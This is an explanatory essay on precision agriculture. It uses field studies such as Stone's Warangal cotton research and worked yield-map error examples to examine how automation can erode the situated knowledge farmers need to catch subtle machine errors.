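# How automation can erode the practical knowledge needed to oversee it: evidence from precision agriculture

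## What situated knowledge is and which farm tasks have been automated

Precision agriculture uses sensors, satellite positioning, data and software to vary the treatment of a crop or herd by spot, plant or animal. It began on large farms in the Midwestern United States in the 1990s (Legal Planet, *The Farm Is Not an Algorithm*, 2023) and now includes harvesters that map yield, tractors that steer themselves and robots that milk cows unattended. Farmers who use these machines hand over some of the work through which they used to get to know their land and animals, but they still have to notice when a machine gets something wrong. Anyone who checks work done by software, whether a medical diagnosis or a computer program, is in a similar position.

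A Dutch grower, van den Borne, describes one such error in *Dutch precision farming pioneer sees 1 a year yield benefit*, a trade-press profile in Future Farming. Some parts of his land yielded less than others, so he measured the crop's biomass (the amount of plant growth) during the season and varied the nitrogen fertiliser from place to place, expecting the differences to even out. He says he was on the wrong track for the first few years because he had forgotten about the effect of cultivations, the working of the soil itself. The biomass readings may well have been correct throughout, and a fertiliser plan that followed them would have looked like any other. He was wrong about why the weak patches were weak. Only someone who knew the history of the fields could have questioned that explanation, and even he took several seasons to do so.

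An error like this is subtle because the output looks normal, no alarm goes off, and only someone who knows the case would doubt it. Failures that set off an alarm are tiresome but obvious. For *Technology and restructuring the social field of dairy farming*, Butler and Holloway (2016) interviewed British dairy farmers with and without milking robots, and one robot owner told them he had had an alarm on about seven nights running. A farmer without a robot said that the machine detects a drop in milk or mastitis, an udder infection, but cannot assess a cow's general health by seeing that she is bright, alert and chewing the cud. This farmer was judging the robot as an outsider, but robot owners in the study agreed that somebody has to look at the cow, and described checking feet, coats and cudding themselves.

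Oversight means checking an automated system's work with the power to correct or stop it. That power is useless without the ability to tell good output from bad. A farmer who can halt the fertiliser spreader at any moment, but cannot tell a sensible plan from a foolish one, will not know when to halt it.

### Situated and tacit knowledge

Situated knowledge is knowledge of a particular place, herd or case that a person gains by working with it and can hardly use elsewhere. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The usual formulation is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's, from 1966, that "we know more than we can tell", and Butler and Holloway apply it to keeping dairy cows. Knowledge can be one without the other. A farmer who knows that the north corner floods in April has situated knowledge but could type it into a program, while knowing how to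 balance on a bicycle is tacit but works on any street. Knowledge that is both situated and tacit is the difficult kind to automate.

In *What farmers know*, Krzywoszynska (2015) set out to record how people acquire situated knowledge. She spent nine months as an apprentice vineyard worker at a winemaking cooperative in Piedmont, in northern Italy. The rule for winter pruning was to leave one cane, which would bear the coming season's fruit, and one spur, which would later become a cane. She understood the rule but could not apply it, because she could not find the spur in the tangle of an unpruned vine, however often her colleagues showed her. The cooperative did not let novices prune vines in winter. Her field diary contrasts the three years of hands-on training for that job with the fifteen-minute tutorial for thinning green shoots in spring, when the vine is still growing and a worker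 can make up for a small mistake later.

She began to learn from the spring work. Handling the shoots every day, she saw buds become branches and flowers become grapes, and came to see a vine as something with a past and a future. She also saw how experienced workers treat rules. When two shoots grow close together from one bud, the rule of thumb is to keep only the shoot that carries grapes. While showing her this, a colleague she calls Lena ran her fingers along the other shoot, found a bunch there too, and left both because the crop was poor that year.

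Krzywoszynska's larger argument is about care, meaning the practical work of keeping vines, vineyard and business going. She argues that good care takes attentiveness, responsiveness and adaptation. She finds the same qualities at the higher levels of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which novices follow rules and experts respond to the situation. She concludes that only people with situated expertise can care well.

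One apprenticeship cannot show that experienced pruners get better harvests, and she did not try to measure that. Her own account includes cases where expertise failed. The team came across vines that someone had pruned without leaving a spur. For years one vineyard grew nothing but branches, even after they changed how they trained the vines and then changed it back. When grapes were scarce one summer, the senior workers suggested the weather two years earlier, the removal of too many buds, an outbreak of mildew and the lean years that normally occur, but did not settle on any of these explanations. This matters less for oversight than it might seem, because a checker has to notice that something is wrong, and people can often do that well before they know why.

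### Doing, judging and knowing what "well" means

The word "skill" often covers three abilities: doing a task, judging whether someone has done it well, and knowing what counts as doing it well in a particular place. In the vineyard, the first is making the pruning cut, and the second is noticing that a pruned vine lacks its spur. The third is harder to pin down because the standard changes with local conditions. The team leader told his workers that twelve bunches per plant were fine at the bottom of one vineyard but too many at the top, where the vines had suffered more from lack of rain. A colleague added that the years after planting had been very dry, so the roots had stayed short. An inspector who applied the twelve-bunch standard at the top would have approved vines with too many bunches.

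A farmer can be able to judge a task without yet being able to do it well. Dimitrievski and Jönsson (2026), in *Farming is learned in the field, not in the classroom!*, describe a young organic farmer in North Macedonia whose brother had learned at school that rain and irrigation wash nutrients downhill. The brother reasoned that ploughing across the slope instead of up and down would make yields more even, and this made sense to both of them. But the family had always ploughed that field in one direction, and the attempt left it bumpy. Years later it was still bumpy in places. The farmer could not yet plough well across the slope, but he could see that he had ploughed badly. Dimitrievski and Jönsson remark that the field itself became the standard of evaluation. The bumps were evidence of poor ploughing, but they did not disprove the school theory about nutrients.

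Automation is a greater worry for oversight if judging a task well depends on having done it. Krzywoszynska's experience with vines in winter suggests that it can, since explanation and demonstration did not enable her to see the spur. A restaurant critic, however, need not be able to cook, and if farming were the same, a farmer could leave the work to a machine and still judge it. How much judgement depends on practice probably varies with the task. Any neighbour can see bumps in a field, but the right number of bunches depends on roots and rainfall that nobody can see on the day.

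The standard for a good farmer can also shift. Gugganig and Bronson suggest in *Perspective* that a "good" farmer may come to mean one who trusts big data over a neighbour, gut intuition or tacit knowledge. A farmer who adopts that standard has less reason to inspect the farm in person.

### What the machines have taken over

Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch agricultural university, describes precision farming as a chain. Sensors take readings, software diagnoses the state of the crop or soil and works out whether and how to treat each location, machines carry out the treatment, and after an evaluation the chain starts again. Farmers can automate some steps and do the rest themselves, so it helps to distinguish between sensing, recommending, deciding and acting.

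A yield monitor senses how much crop each part of the field is giving and shows this to the driver of a combine harvester in real time. Farmers can turn the record into a yield map. CropSAT, the program at the centre of *Considering farmers situated knowledge*, uses satellite images to calculate and recommend how much nitrogen to spread on each part of a field. Software that turns farm data into advice like this is called a decision support system.

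An automated system can recommend a dose or set it, and the difference is easy to miss from the tractor seat because the same spreader may cross the same field in both cases. *Precision Farming*, from the farm-machinery magazine *The Furrow*, describes both approaches. In one, the farmer compares a map of planned doses with personal knowledge of the land and corrects the map. In the other, sensors on the machine adjust the dose on the move by predefined rules, and the operator makes no active decision about how much goes where.

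Autosteering, which uses satellite signals to guide the tractor across the field, is the clearest example of acting. A milking robot combines all these functions in one stall. It identifies each cow by an electronic tag, cleans the udder, attaches and removes the milking cups, and records data on yield and health.

In *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy* (2022), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone objects to calling all such technology "decision support" and places it on a continuum instead. Services that deliver weather reports or market prices are at one end, and leave every decision to the farmer. Programs that answer a farmer's query about a diseased plant come next, followed by systems that send unrequested advice or prescribe which seed to buy, based on criteria the farmer cannot inspect. Autonomous tractors are at the far end. The further along a tool is, the less of the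 reasoning behind a decision the farmer can see and check.

Estimates of how common these technologies are depend on which tools and farms are counted. In the US Department of Agriculture's survey *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), 22 percent of American farms reported using precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27 percent in 2023. The share was 50 percent in North Dakota and 4 percent in West Virginia. The survey question covers everything from satellite guidance to electronic tags, and the department counts as a farm any place that sells, or normally would sell, $1,000 of produce a year, so the figures include a great many very small farms.

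Size makes an enormous difference. USDA's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024) gives these figures for family farms in 2023:

| Technology | Small farms | Large-scale farms |
|---|---|---|
| Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps | 13% | 68% |
| Autosteering | 9% | 70% |
| Variable-rate seeding, fertilising or spraying | 5% | 45% |
| Wearable sensors for livestock | 1% | 12% |

The first three rows cover farms that harvest crops, and the last covers farms that sell livestock products. Among large-scale farms that produce milk, 19 percent had milking robots. Measured by land instead of by farm, adoption looks widespread in some places. Stone cites earlier estimates that farmers used digital tools of some kind on more than 75 percent of American corn acres and two-thirds of Dutch arable land.

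Of the farms with milking robots, 77 percent gave saving labour time as a reason for using them, and 64 percent of those with autosteering cited less fatigue. But milking by hand or in a parlour also kept farmers near their cows, and the conventional farmers whom Butler and Holloway interviewed valued it partly as a daily chance to check the animals.

### Deskilling, from the factory to the farm

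The fear that machines take the skill out of work is much older than precision agriculture. Its best-known modern statement is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American metalworker turned publisher. Braverman argued that management in the tradition of the engineer Frederick Taylor separates conception from execution, so that managers and technical staff plan the work and workers carry it out. One of his examples was the machine tool that runs on coded instructions. Machinists used to study the drawing, plan the cuts and make them. With the new tools, a programmer plans the cuts in an office, and the person who loads the machine may watch it all day and learn very little about why the cuts come in that order.

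This process is known as deskilling. The term covers both the loss of skills people once had and the disruption of how they keep those skills up to date. The second part comes from Stone, who treats skill as continual learning rather than a fixed store of knowledge.

Braverman's account only partly fits farming. In his factory, one group takes planning away from another, whereas a family farmer often chooses to buy the software that replaces their own planning. Glover and Sumberg (2025), in *Special issue*, distinguish two worries in the farm debate. One is that decisions pass to agribusiness companies and other outside interests, which is close to Braverman's account. The other is that farmers' attention moves from plants and pests to devices and data, which can happen even when the farm's owner still makes every decision. For subtle failures, the loss of attention seems the more direct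 threat, because people cannot use something they did not see to question a reading.

Glover and Sumberg also reject the idea that new technology simply reduces skill overall, because people gain some skills as they lose others. Stone himself thinks digital tools probably pose no new threat to the autonomy of industrial farmers, many of whom have for decades paid others to make their decisions. He may be right about autonomy, but those farmers might still be unable to catch a bad recommendation. It would be useful to know how well they could do this before the software arrived.

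### Why farming is a useful case

The question is whether people who hand a task to a machine keep enough knowledge of the particular case to catch the machine's subtle failures, and what determines whether they do. Farming has used automation long enough to provide some answers. According to the USDA, farmers used autosteering on 5.3 percent of planted corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016, so some farmers learned the work before the machines came and others have little experience of doing it without them.

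Farm owners also bear the results of their decisions, since an owner who accepts a bad fertiliser plan pays for the fertiliser and loses yield. If they still miss errors, carelessness is a weak explanation. However, this incentive is weaker than it sounds. Writing about a study of Kansas farms in *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, Fiechter (2026) notes that farmers often struggle to identify their financial return from the technology. Losses they cannot trace to the machine will not prompt them to check it.

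Other evidence comes from field studies, in which researchers have worked beside farmers or interviewed them at length about what they look at and when they overrule a device. Most of these studies are small. Butler and Holloway's British interviews covered ten pairs of neighbouring farms, one with a robot and one without, plus three case-study farms. These studies can show how a farmer comes to doubt a machine, or stops doubting it, but they cannot measure how often errors go unnoticed. Technical measurements fill this gap less well than one might expect. *Imprecision farming* (Visser, Sippel and Thiemann, 2021) points out that hardly anyone has comprehensively examined the claim of greater accuracy on which precision farming rests.

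## How farmers learn from their own fields and what interrupts that learning

A farmer who doubts a machine's reading usually does so because of something learned earlier, perhaps from a failed crop or from a neighbour who did better. One of the most detailed accounts of how farmers build up such knowledge, and how that process breaks down, is Stone's (2007) *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*. It examines how smallholders in a cotton district of southern India choose which seed to buy each summer, a decision that involves no machine. Stone concluded that most of them had little chance of learning from their own fields which seed to buy.

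### Learning from results and learning from other people

Stone starts with two terms from the study of cultural evolution. Environmental learning means observing how well a practice works, on one's own farm or a neighbour's, and acting on the result. Social learning means imitating other people or taking instruction from them. Imitation has known biases. Under prestige bias, a farmer copies a respected neighbour whether or not that neighbour has done well with the practice. Under conformist bias, a farmer adopts a practice because many others have.

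Farmers need to copy one another because nobody works out how to farm a field from scratch. A farmer's own results also mean little without others to compare them with. In one of Stone's examples, a grower harvests six quintals (600 kilograms) of cotton an acre from a seed brand called Brahma. That figure becomes informative when the grower hears that a neighbour got much less from the same seed, and the two can then argue about whether soil or spraying made the difference.

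A farmer who plants Brahma because everyone else does is assuming that somebody tried it and had a decent crop. If somebody did, copying spreads the result without every farmer having to repeat the trial, and each new harvest gives the copier a chance to find out that the advice was wrong.

Stone calls the combined result of these two processes skilling, which he defines as developing the ability to perform with a technology under variable conditions. The idea of farming as a performance comes from the anthropologist Paul Richards. A farmer has to work with knowledge of the crop, a guess about the season, and whatever labour and credit are available. A skilled farmer knows that a seed needs a lot of water and could also get the crop through a dry July with a borrowed pump.

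Theorists of cultural evolution expect people to copy more when their own trials are expensive or misleading. Copying is reasonable for each person, but if everyone copies, nobody produces the results that make copying worthwhile. Stone thinks this is roughly what happened in Warangal.

### What makes a field hard to learn from

He names three obstacles that make environmental learning harder or less accurate: inconsistent effects, a technology that farmers cannot recognise, and change that is too fast.

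Insecticides are his example of inconsistency. A spray may work one year and fail the next because the pests have become resistant, or because it also killed the insects that ate them, and a farmer can hardly monitor either. Recognition is even more basic, since a farmer learns nothing about a seed from a good harvest if the packet held a different one. Even a seed that is clearly labelled and behaves the same every year may disappear from the shops before anyone has learned to use it well.

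Psychologists have identified similar conditions for learning. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and that the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Inconsistent effects make the cues irregular, mislabelled seed spoils the feedback, and rapid change cuts the practice short. Even in a well-run seed market, a cotton grower has only one harvest a year to learn from. Kahneman and Klein were mainly concerned with individual experts, but a village of farmers who compare results could learn in one season what a single grower would need decades to find out, so they lose a great deal when social learning breaks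 down.

Stone takes the term "deskilling" from Braverman's account of the factory, but he thinks farms differ from factories in three ways. Farming keeps changing with prices, pests, neighbours and government policy, so farmers have to keep renewing their skill. Farmers also learn by watching and often helping with each other's work, whereas factory workers learn much less this way and are not responsible for the overall production strategy. Most importantly, deskilled farmers still need the skill they can no longer acquire.

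A slaughterhouse can run well with workers who do not know a sirloin from a fillet, because its managers have divided the job so that nobody on the line needs to know. A farmer, by contrast, still has to choose seeds even when he cannot tell them apart. Stone compares this farmer to a chef who must keep inventing dishes while someone changes the labels on the ingredients and the stove's temperature fluctuates. Anyone who has to check an automated system is more like the farmer than the slaughterhouse worker, because they still need to use judgement after the machine has taken over the task.

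Two earlier studies connected deskilling with particular farm technologies. According to Stone, the historian Deborah Fitzgerald argued that hybrid maize turned American farmers from breeders of their own varieties into passive customers of seed firms. Hybrids are crosses that yield well for one generation, so farmers have to buy fresh seed every year. In its 1936 catalogue, Funk Bros. told farmers, "You may not know which strain to order. Just order FUNK'S HYBRID CORN." In 1995, Vandeman described a vicious circle in pest control, in which farmers who know less about insect ecology spray more, and the spraying leads to resistant pests and contaminated land.

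The maize growers are a doubtful case of deskilling by Stone's own definition. Stephen Brush, an anthropologist who commented on the 2007 paper, asked whether Corn Belt farmers who buy seed know less than their grandfathers, who never had to deal with futures markets or large loans. Stone replied that losing an obsolete skill is not deskilling in his sense. The farmers no longer needed to breed maize because they could buy the work of professional breeders, and their seeds were recognisable and consistent enough for them to choose sensibly. The pesticide case fits the definition better, since a farmer who knows little about insects still has to decide when to spray.

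### Choosing cotton seed in Warangal

India approved its first genetically modified crop, Bt cotton, in 2002. The plant carries a gene from a soil bacterium that makes it produce a poison against bollworms, caterpillars that severely damage cotton. In the Warangal City seed shops that Stone surveyed, Bt seeds rose from 1 percent of the cotton seed market in 2003 to 20 percent in 2004 and 62 percent in 2005. Monsanto, the company behind the gene, attributed such growth to farmers who had tried the seed on small plots, liked the results and planted more. If Monsanto was right, Warangal would be a good example of environmental learning.

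Stone had worked in the district since 2000 and had reason to doubt it. In the summer of 2005 he surveyed 37 shops, which had sold 125 brands of cotton seed from 61 companies over three years. Of the 78 brands they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. A farmer could have grown most of the others for no more than two seasons.

The names on the packets didn't help much either. A local cotton expert told Stone that a popular brand called Bunny was identical to four others. Companies sometimes renamed an unpopular seed and sold it again, and some packed different seeds under one brand. Warangal City's only government inspector visited fewer than half the shops. His samples were tested for purity and germination, but not for whether the seed matched the label.

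To find out which seeds farmers chose in this market, Stone and the economist A. Sudarshan Reddy surveyed random samples of households with small, medium and large landholdings in 2003, 2004 and 2005, expanding from four villages to nine. The data cover seed choices from 2002 to 2005, with 147 cotton-growing households in the first year and 409 to 591 in each later year.

Many villages took up one seed brand and dropped it a year or two later. In Gudeppad, Chitra went from negligible to the most popular seed in 2004 and had virtually disappeared by 2005. Gemini became the favourite in Kalleda the same year but made no impression in Ravuru, which is less than four kilometres away and has similar soils and access to the same shops. Neither growers nor seed sellers could give an agricultural reason for the differences.

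Switching alone does not prove that farmers have stopped learning. The agricultural economist Matin Qaim surveyed 375 Indian cotton growers and found that more than half of those who adopted Bt seed gave it up after the 2002 season, but many returned to it a year or two later. He considered this a normal part of learning. Stone's best evidence against that reading is that many farmers planted new seed without keeping any familiar seed for comparison. In 2003, 59 percent of all seed choices were brands that the household had never grown before, and 70 percent of the households planting a new brand put their entire cotton area under new seed. In a classic study of hybrid maize in Iowa, farmers had typically begun by planting the new seed on 30 percent of their maize area.

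They also knew little about the seed they had planted. In the 2004 survey, 45 percent said they did not know how much water their main cotton seed needed. Most claimed to know its boll size, the size of the pod that holds the fibre, which was a trait they valued highly. But when Stone asked growers of the most popular Bt seed in 2005, only 44 percent of those who claimed to know gave the right answer, medium. The rest split fairly evenly between large and small. These answers illustrate Kahneman and Klein's warning that people's confidence is a poor guide to the soundness of their intuition.

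The Chitra fad shows that social learning can happen with almost no trial of the seed. A marketer who had grown up in Gudeppad gave a free box of Chitra to a respected farmer, whom Stone calls Nagaraju Reddy, and later brought other farmers to see the crop. Of 25 Chitra growers who gave a main reason for choosing it the next year, 16 named Nagaraju. None of the Chitra growers Stone interviewed could describe what they had seen in his field beyond a "good yield". Nagaraju had grown five brands the year he tried Chitra. Chitra yielded about 15 quintals an acre, three others about 14 and the fifth about 10.

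A yield difference of one quintal an acre between two seeds is very hard to detect. Across 341 plantings in Stone's 2003 data, yields averaged 7.9 quintals an acre, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.3. The usual formula for comparing two averages is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where n is the number of fields needed for each seed, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. Detecting a difference of one quintal would take about 170 fields for each seed. A farmer who planted the seeds side by side would need fewer, because soil and weather would vary less, but the median cotton area was two acres, which left little room for repeated plots.

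The Bt surge of 2005 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. A single brand, RCH-2-Bt, made up 45 percent of seed choices in the survey, although it cost about four times as much as ordinary seed. Several farmers told Stone they chose it because others seemed to be buying it. Stone thought the only real difference from earlier fads was that most villages had the same one at once.

### Other explanations for the seed fads

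*Current Anthropology* published the paper with ten comments, some of which offer serious alternative explanations. Pierre-Benoit Joly suggested that the seeds might differ so little that farmers had no reason to care which one they bought. Stone answered that people stay loyal to brands of toothpaste that hardly differ, so similarity alone would not produce fads. He also denied that the seeds were alike. In 2004 a bacterial disease badly damaged some brands and spared others, and fake seed could mean losing the whole crop.

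Later fieldwork gives Joly some support. Flachs (2019), in *Cultivating Knowledge*, describes research in the same region from 2012 onwards. By then, companies had released more than 1,200 brands of Bt seed. In 2013, the average yields of six especially popular brands in his villages differed by less than yields typically varied among fields of any one brand. If that holds generally, farmers who choose seed by fashion lose little in an ordinary year. They could still lose a lot in a year of disease or fake seed, and average yields are a poor guide to such rare failures.

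Flachs, Stone and another colleague also analysed what predicted farmers' choices in two villages. Yield was not a significant predictor, and farmers were less likely to plant a brand they had already grown. The best predictor was whether the nearest neighbour had it. This agrees closely with Stone's account, but it is not a fully independent check, because Flachs was Stone's doctoral student and set out to continue his research.

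The most damaging objection seems to be that of Ronald Herring, a political scientist, who argued that Stone had no evidence that Warangal farmers had ever chosen cotton seed skilfully. Their grandfathers might have planted the same low-yielding crop every year out of habit, in which case there was little skill to lose. Stone conceded that nobody had data on how earlier generations learned, but maintained that their yields, though lower, had been more predictable.

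David Cleveland proposed in his comment that Stone compare cotton with rice or another traditional crop, and Flachs's fieldwork provides that comparison. The farmers who could not agree on the traits of a cotton seed knew their rice in detail. They sorted it by taste and grain thickness, felt the seed for damage, often saved it from year to year and changed varieties slowly. This is good evidence that the cotton market, rather than a general lack of ability, caused their difficulty with cotton. It does not fully answer Herring, because farmers who know rice well may never have known cotton well.

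Poverty may also explain part of the pattern. Robert Tripp pointed out that 30 percent of an Iowa farm was far more land than most of these growers had in total, and that a trial is a luxury when the smallest packet of Bt seed costs $38. He preferred that universities or farmers' organisations run the trials and publish simple findings, such as that a variety does badly on sandy soil. On this view, the remedy for poor environmental learning is better social learning based on proper trials.

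Other commentators questioned the focus on yield. David Mosse argued that buying a particular seed can express a family tie, a debt to a patron or a wish to seem modern, and that calling it a fad hides this. Stone doubted that such motives could explain a succession of short-lived favourite seeds. But Flachs met a farmer, Malothu, whose approach to pesticide fits Mosse's point: "If they spray four times, you have to spray five." He wanted his neighbours to see him looking after his crop, regardless of what the insects were doing.

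First-hand work did not guarantee good judgement among cotton farmers in Warangal. Households still grew their own crop, but men bought most of the seed while women, often hired workers, did most of the weeding and picking. Flachs observes that the people who handled every plant were therefore rarely the ones who chose what to plant. In Gujarat, in western India, Esha Shah reported that knowledgeable cotton farmers ran successful trials but seldom did the skilled manual work, which they left to tenants and badly paid labourers. These farmers seem to have judged well without doing much of the work themselves, so it may be enough to be near the results and able to trace them to a cause.

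### Higher yields with a seed that farmers could not assess

On the whole, these farmers did not do badly despite being deskilled. Stone (2011), in *Field versus Farm in Warangal*, compared four of the villages in 2003, when almost nobody grew Bt cotton, and in 2007, when almost everyone did. Earlier studies had often compared adopters of the new seed with non-adopters, but the adopters tended to be richer and better at farming to begin with. Comparing whole villages before and after adoption avoids that problem.

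| Village | Yield in 2003 (quintals per hectare) | Yield in 2007 | Insecticide sprayings in 2003 | Sprayings in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudeppad | 22.8 | 30.4 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| Kalleda | 11.1 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Ravuru | 11.4 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Saireddypally | 24.8 | 22.4 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| All four | 19.7 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 4.7 |

Yields rose by 18 percent overall and sprayings fell by 55 percent. The real improvement in yields was probably larger, because high-yielding Gudeppad supplied 61 percent of the records in 2003 and 33 percent in 2007. With the 2003 mix of villages, the 2007 averages would give a rise of about 31 percent. The decline in Saireddypally was not statistically significant.

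Bt seed may not explain all of the improvement. Comparing two years cannot separate the seed's effect from that of everything else that changed, although Stone found that rainfall explained very little. Statewide cotton yields had also begun to recover from a slump about four years before Bt seed arrived. But the fall in spraying was large and occurred in every village, and the plant's toxicity to bollworms is an obvious explanation for it.

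Farmers can evidently benefit from a good technology that they are unable to evaluate, but they lack a way of noticing when it stops being good. By 2007 the pests had changed. Farmers attributed 77 percent of that year's sprayings to aphids and other sap-sucking insects, which Bt does not target, and only 23 percent to caterpillars. They noticed the aphids, which leave darkened and shrivelled leaves. But four versions of the Bt technology were on the market by 2008, in 281 branded hybrids, and none of the farmers or sellers whom Stone interviewed that year understood that there were four or how they differed.

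The fads did not die out as people gained experience. RCH-2-Bt lost popularity, and in 2008 nearly 88 percent of cotton-growing households bought at least one box of another Bt seed, Mallika. In a small 2010 survey of two villages, the figure for 2009 was 49 percent. Stone distinguishes between the field, where Bt cotton had done well against a serious pest, and the farm, where people still had to make decisions in a market they could not follow. He suspects the bollworm problem was itself a symptom, since farmers had taken up hybrids that attracted pests and then sprayed until the pests became resistant. Each new remedy could relieve the damage while making the next decision harder.

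He does not think genetic modification inherently deskills farmers. The Warangal fads began before Bt seed arrived, and in Gujarat the same technology seems to have had the opposite effect. An unapproved Bt hybrid appeared there around 1999 and performed very well. After regulators banned it, its parent lines reached farmers, many of whom began to breed their own Bt cotton. They could also buy much of their seed loose, which made small trials easier than Warangal's one-acre packs did. Shah found that seed producers tried several local female parents over three or four seasons before settling on one. They knew what they were planting, and it changed slowly enough for them to compare results. Gujarat also differs from Warangal in other ways, including the wealth and power of its cotton farmers, so the comparison cannot show which of these conditions made the difference.

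### From seeds to software

Warangal is weak evidence about what happens when people hand over a task to automation, because cotton seed neither gives farmers recommendations nor relieves them of any work. It is better evidence about whether farmers could tell good results from bad ones before delegating anything. A farmer who cannot judge a seed after growing it would also struggle to judge a program that recommends one.

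The program's designers might have the same difficulty. When Ian Scoones suggested in his comment that information technology could help Warangal's farmers, Stone asked whether any expert in the nearest big city knew how to farm successfully in those conditions. He thought that electronic advice could help with market prices or an unfamiliar crop disease, but that nobody could teach farmers which of 134 cotton seeds to plant that year.

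Stone returned to such tools in his 2022 paper, placing them on a scale from technologies that inform farmers to technologies that make decisions for them. He also added didactic learning, which his earlier account had left out. This is instruction from outside the farm, whether from a seed company, a government adviser or a charity, and he argued that the interests of such teachers never fully match those of the farmers. The marketer who brought visitors to Nagaraju's field was giving this kind of instruction, although the visitors may have thought they were learning from a neighbour.

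Tools that mainly inform farmers might do local learning no harm, and some could help it, for instance by letting farmers exchange videos. Stone is more worried about services that collect data from each farm and return instructions specific to it. One project in the Indian state of Odisha sent 1.3 million farmers up to 24 messages a week, adjusted to their fields, crops and irrigation. Farmers can copy a neighbour's brand of seed or sowing date, but they have little use for a dose that software calculated for the neighbour's soil. If such services recruit the most successful farmers first, the others also lose the people they used to imitate. Farmers who follow rules they cannot inspect may also find it harder to run their own trials.

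Something similar has happened without computers. Rice farmers in Bali used to agree among themselves when to plant, which left many fields fallow at the same time and kept pests down. During the Green Revolution, the campaign to spread high-yielding crops and fertiliser across Asia, experts persuaded them to follow outside advice instead. The advice did not allow for the role of coordinated planting in controlling pests, and pest numbers rose sharply.

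Stone reports no comparable result for digital services. He calls their effects on smallholders speculative because the services have only begun to move into poorer countries and researchers have done very little research on their impact there. He sees little new threat to industrial farmers. He considers the loss of skills less dangerous for those in the United States than for smallholders, because the American farmers have economic safety nets while smallholders have to put avoiding a bad year first.

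## Yield maps and fertiliser software: what farmers still have to know

Unlike the cotton growers of Warangal, who had too little reliable information about their seed, a grain farmer with a yield monitor may have thousands of readings from a single field and has to decide whether to believe them. Farmers use yield maps to plan how much fertiliser to spread in each part of a field, so a mistake in this year's map can lead to the wrong dose next spring. Weighing the grain on a weighbridge will reveal some of these mistakes, but others look like ordinary differences in the soil, and only someone who knows the field would doubt them.

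### From grain flow to nitrogen dose

A yield monitor works out the yield from other measurements. A sensor inside the combine measures how fast grain is flowing past it, and the software divides this by the area that the machine clears each second:

yield = grain flow ÷ (forward speed × cutting width)

Suppose 12 kilograms of grain pass the sensor each second while the combine moves at 1.5 metres a second and cuts a strip 10 metres wide. The machine harvests 15 square metres a second, so the crop is yielding 0.8 kilograms per square metre, or 8 tonnes per hectare. A satellite receiver gives the combine's position, and the software records the yield at that point on the map.

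Errors can enter a yield map at every step. Many flow sensors measure the force of grain hitting a plate, which the monitor converts into a weight. To calibrate it, the farmer weighs a few loads and adjusts the conversion until the monitor's reading matches the scales. If the conversion is set 10 percent too high, every yield figure on the map will be 10 percent too high.

Wet grain weighs more than dry grain, so yield monitors usually convert yields to a standard moisture content. Eight tonnes of grain at 18 percent moisture hold 6.56 tonnes of dry matter, equivalent to about 7.6 tonnes of grain at 14 percent. If the standard is 14 percent and the moisture sensor wrongly reads 14, the monitor reports 8 tonnes, which is nearly 5 percent too high.

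Yield maps can also show the right yield in the wrong place. Grain takes several seconds to travel from the cutting bar to the sensor, while the combine keeps moving. The software corrects for an average delay, but the real delay varies with the machine's speed and load. *Issues in Precision Farming*, guidance from the Canadian provincial department Alberta Agriculture (published in 2001 and last reviewed in 2016), reports that this can stretch yield areas on the map by up to 30 metres even after the correction, though 20 metres is more typical. Because the combine travels in opposite directions on neighbouring strips, the stretching can reach 40 metres. The guidance predicted that monitors would improve, so newer machines may do better.

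It also lists several causes of falsely low or high yield readings. The last strip in a field is often narrower than the rest. If it is 7.5 metres wide but the software assumes 10, an 8-tonne crop appears on the map as 6 tonnes. Driving over ground that the combine has already cut also gives a low reading, and a blockage can give a high one. Mapping software may smooth the data by averaging neighbouring readings, which makes the map easier to read but can remove the jagged edges that would have made a farmer suspicious. Alberta Agriculture warns that a computer may smooth errors out but that they "will multiply when used as a basis for management decisions".

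An invented example shows how such errors affect the fertiliser plan. A farmer wants to replace the nitrogen that the harvest removed, and assumes 20 kilograms per tonne of grain. In the top row of the table, the monitor reads 10 percent high everywhere. In the other two rows, the monitor measures yield correctly but the map has shifted by 20 metres, so a 20-metre strip of poor, gravelly soil appears on the good land next to it.

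| Land | True yield (t/ha) | Mapped yield (t/ha) | Nitrogen to replace (kg/ha) | Nitrogen planned (kg/ha) | Error (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, monitor 10% high | 8.0 | 8.8 | 160 | 176 | +16 |
| Gravel strip, map shifted | 5.0 | 8.0 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Good land beside it, map shifted | 8.0 | 5.0 | 160 | 100 | −60 |

Weighing a load exposes the uniform error. If the trailer holds 8 tonnes and the monitor recorded 8.8, anyone can see that something is wrong without knowing the field. Weighing does not expose the shifted map, because the total harvest and the total amount of fertiliser are both correct. But a farmer who has ploughed that gravel for years could see that the strip is in the wrong place.

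In this example the farmer would have done better without a map. Spreading 160 kilograms everywhere would still have given the gravel 60 kilograms too much, but the good land would have received the right dose. If the gravel were 100 metres wide, a 20-metre shift would affect only its edges, and the map would be well worth having. Alberta Agriculture similarly advises caution about areas shorter than about 40 metres along the combine's track.

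The guidance also recommends comparing maps from several years to see whether the high and low areas stay in the same place. That should expose a blockage, which is unlikely to happen twice at the same spot. The comparison would help less with a time lag if the same combine ran the same lines in the same direction every year, because the shift would recur. Knowledge of the field also has its limits. If a contractor drove the combine, the farmer who studies the map in winter may never have heard where it blocked.

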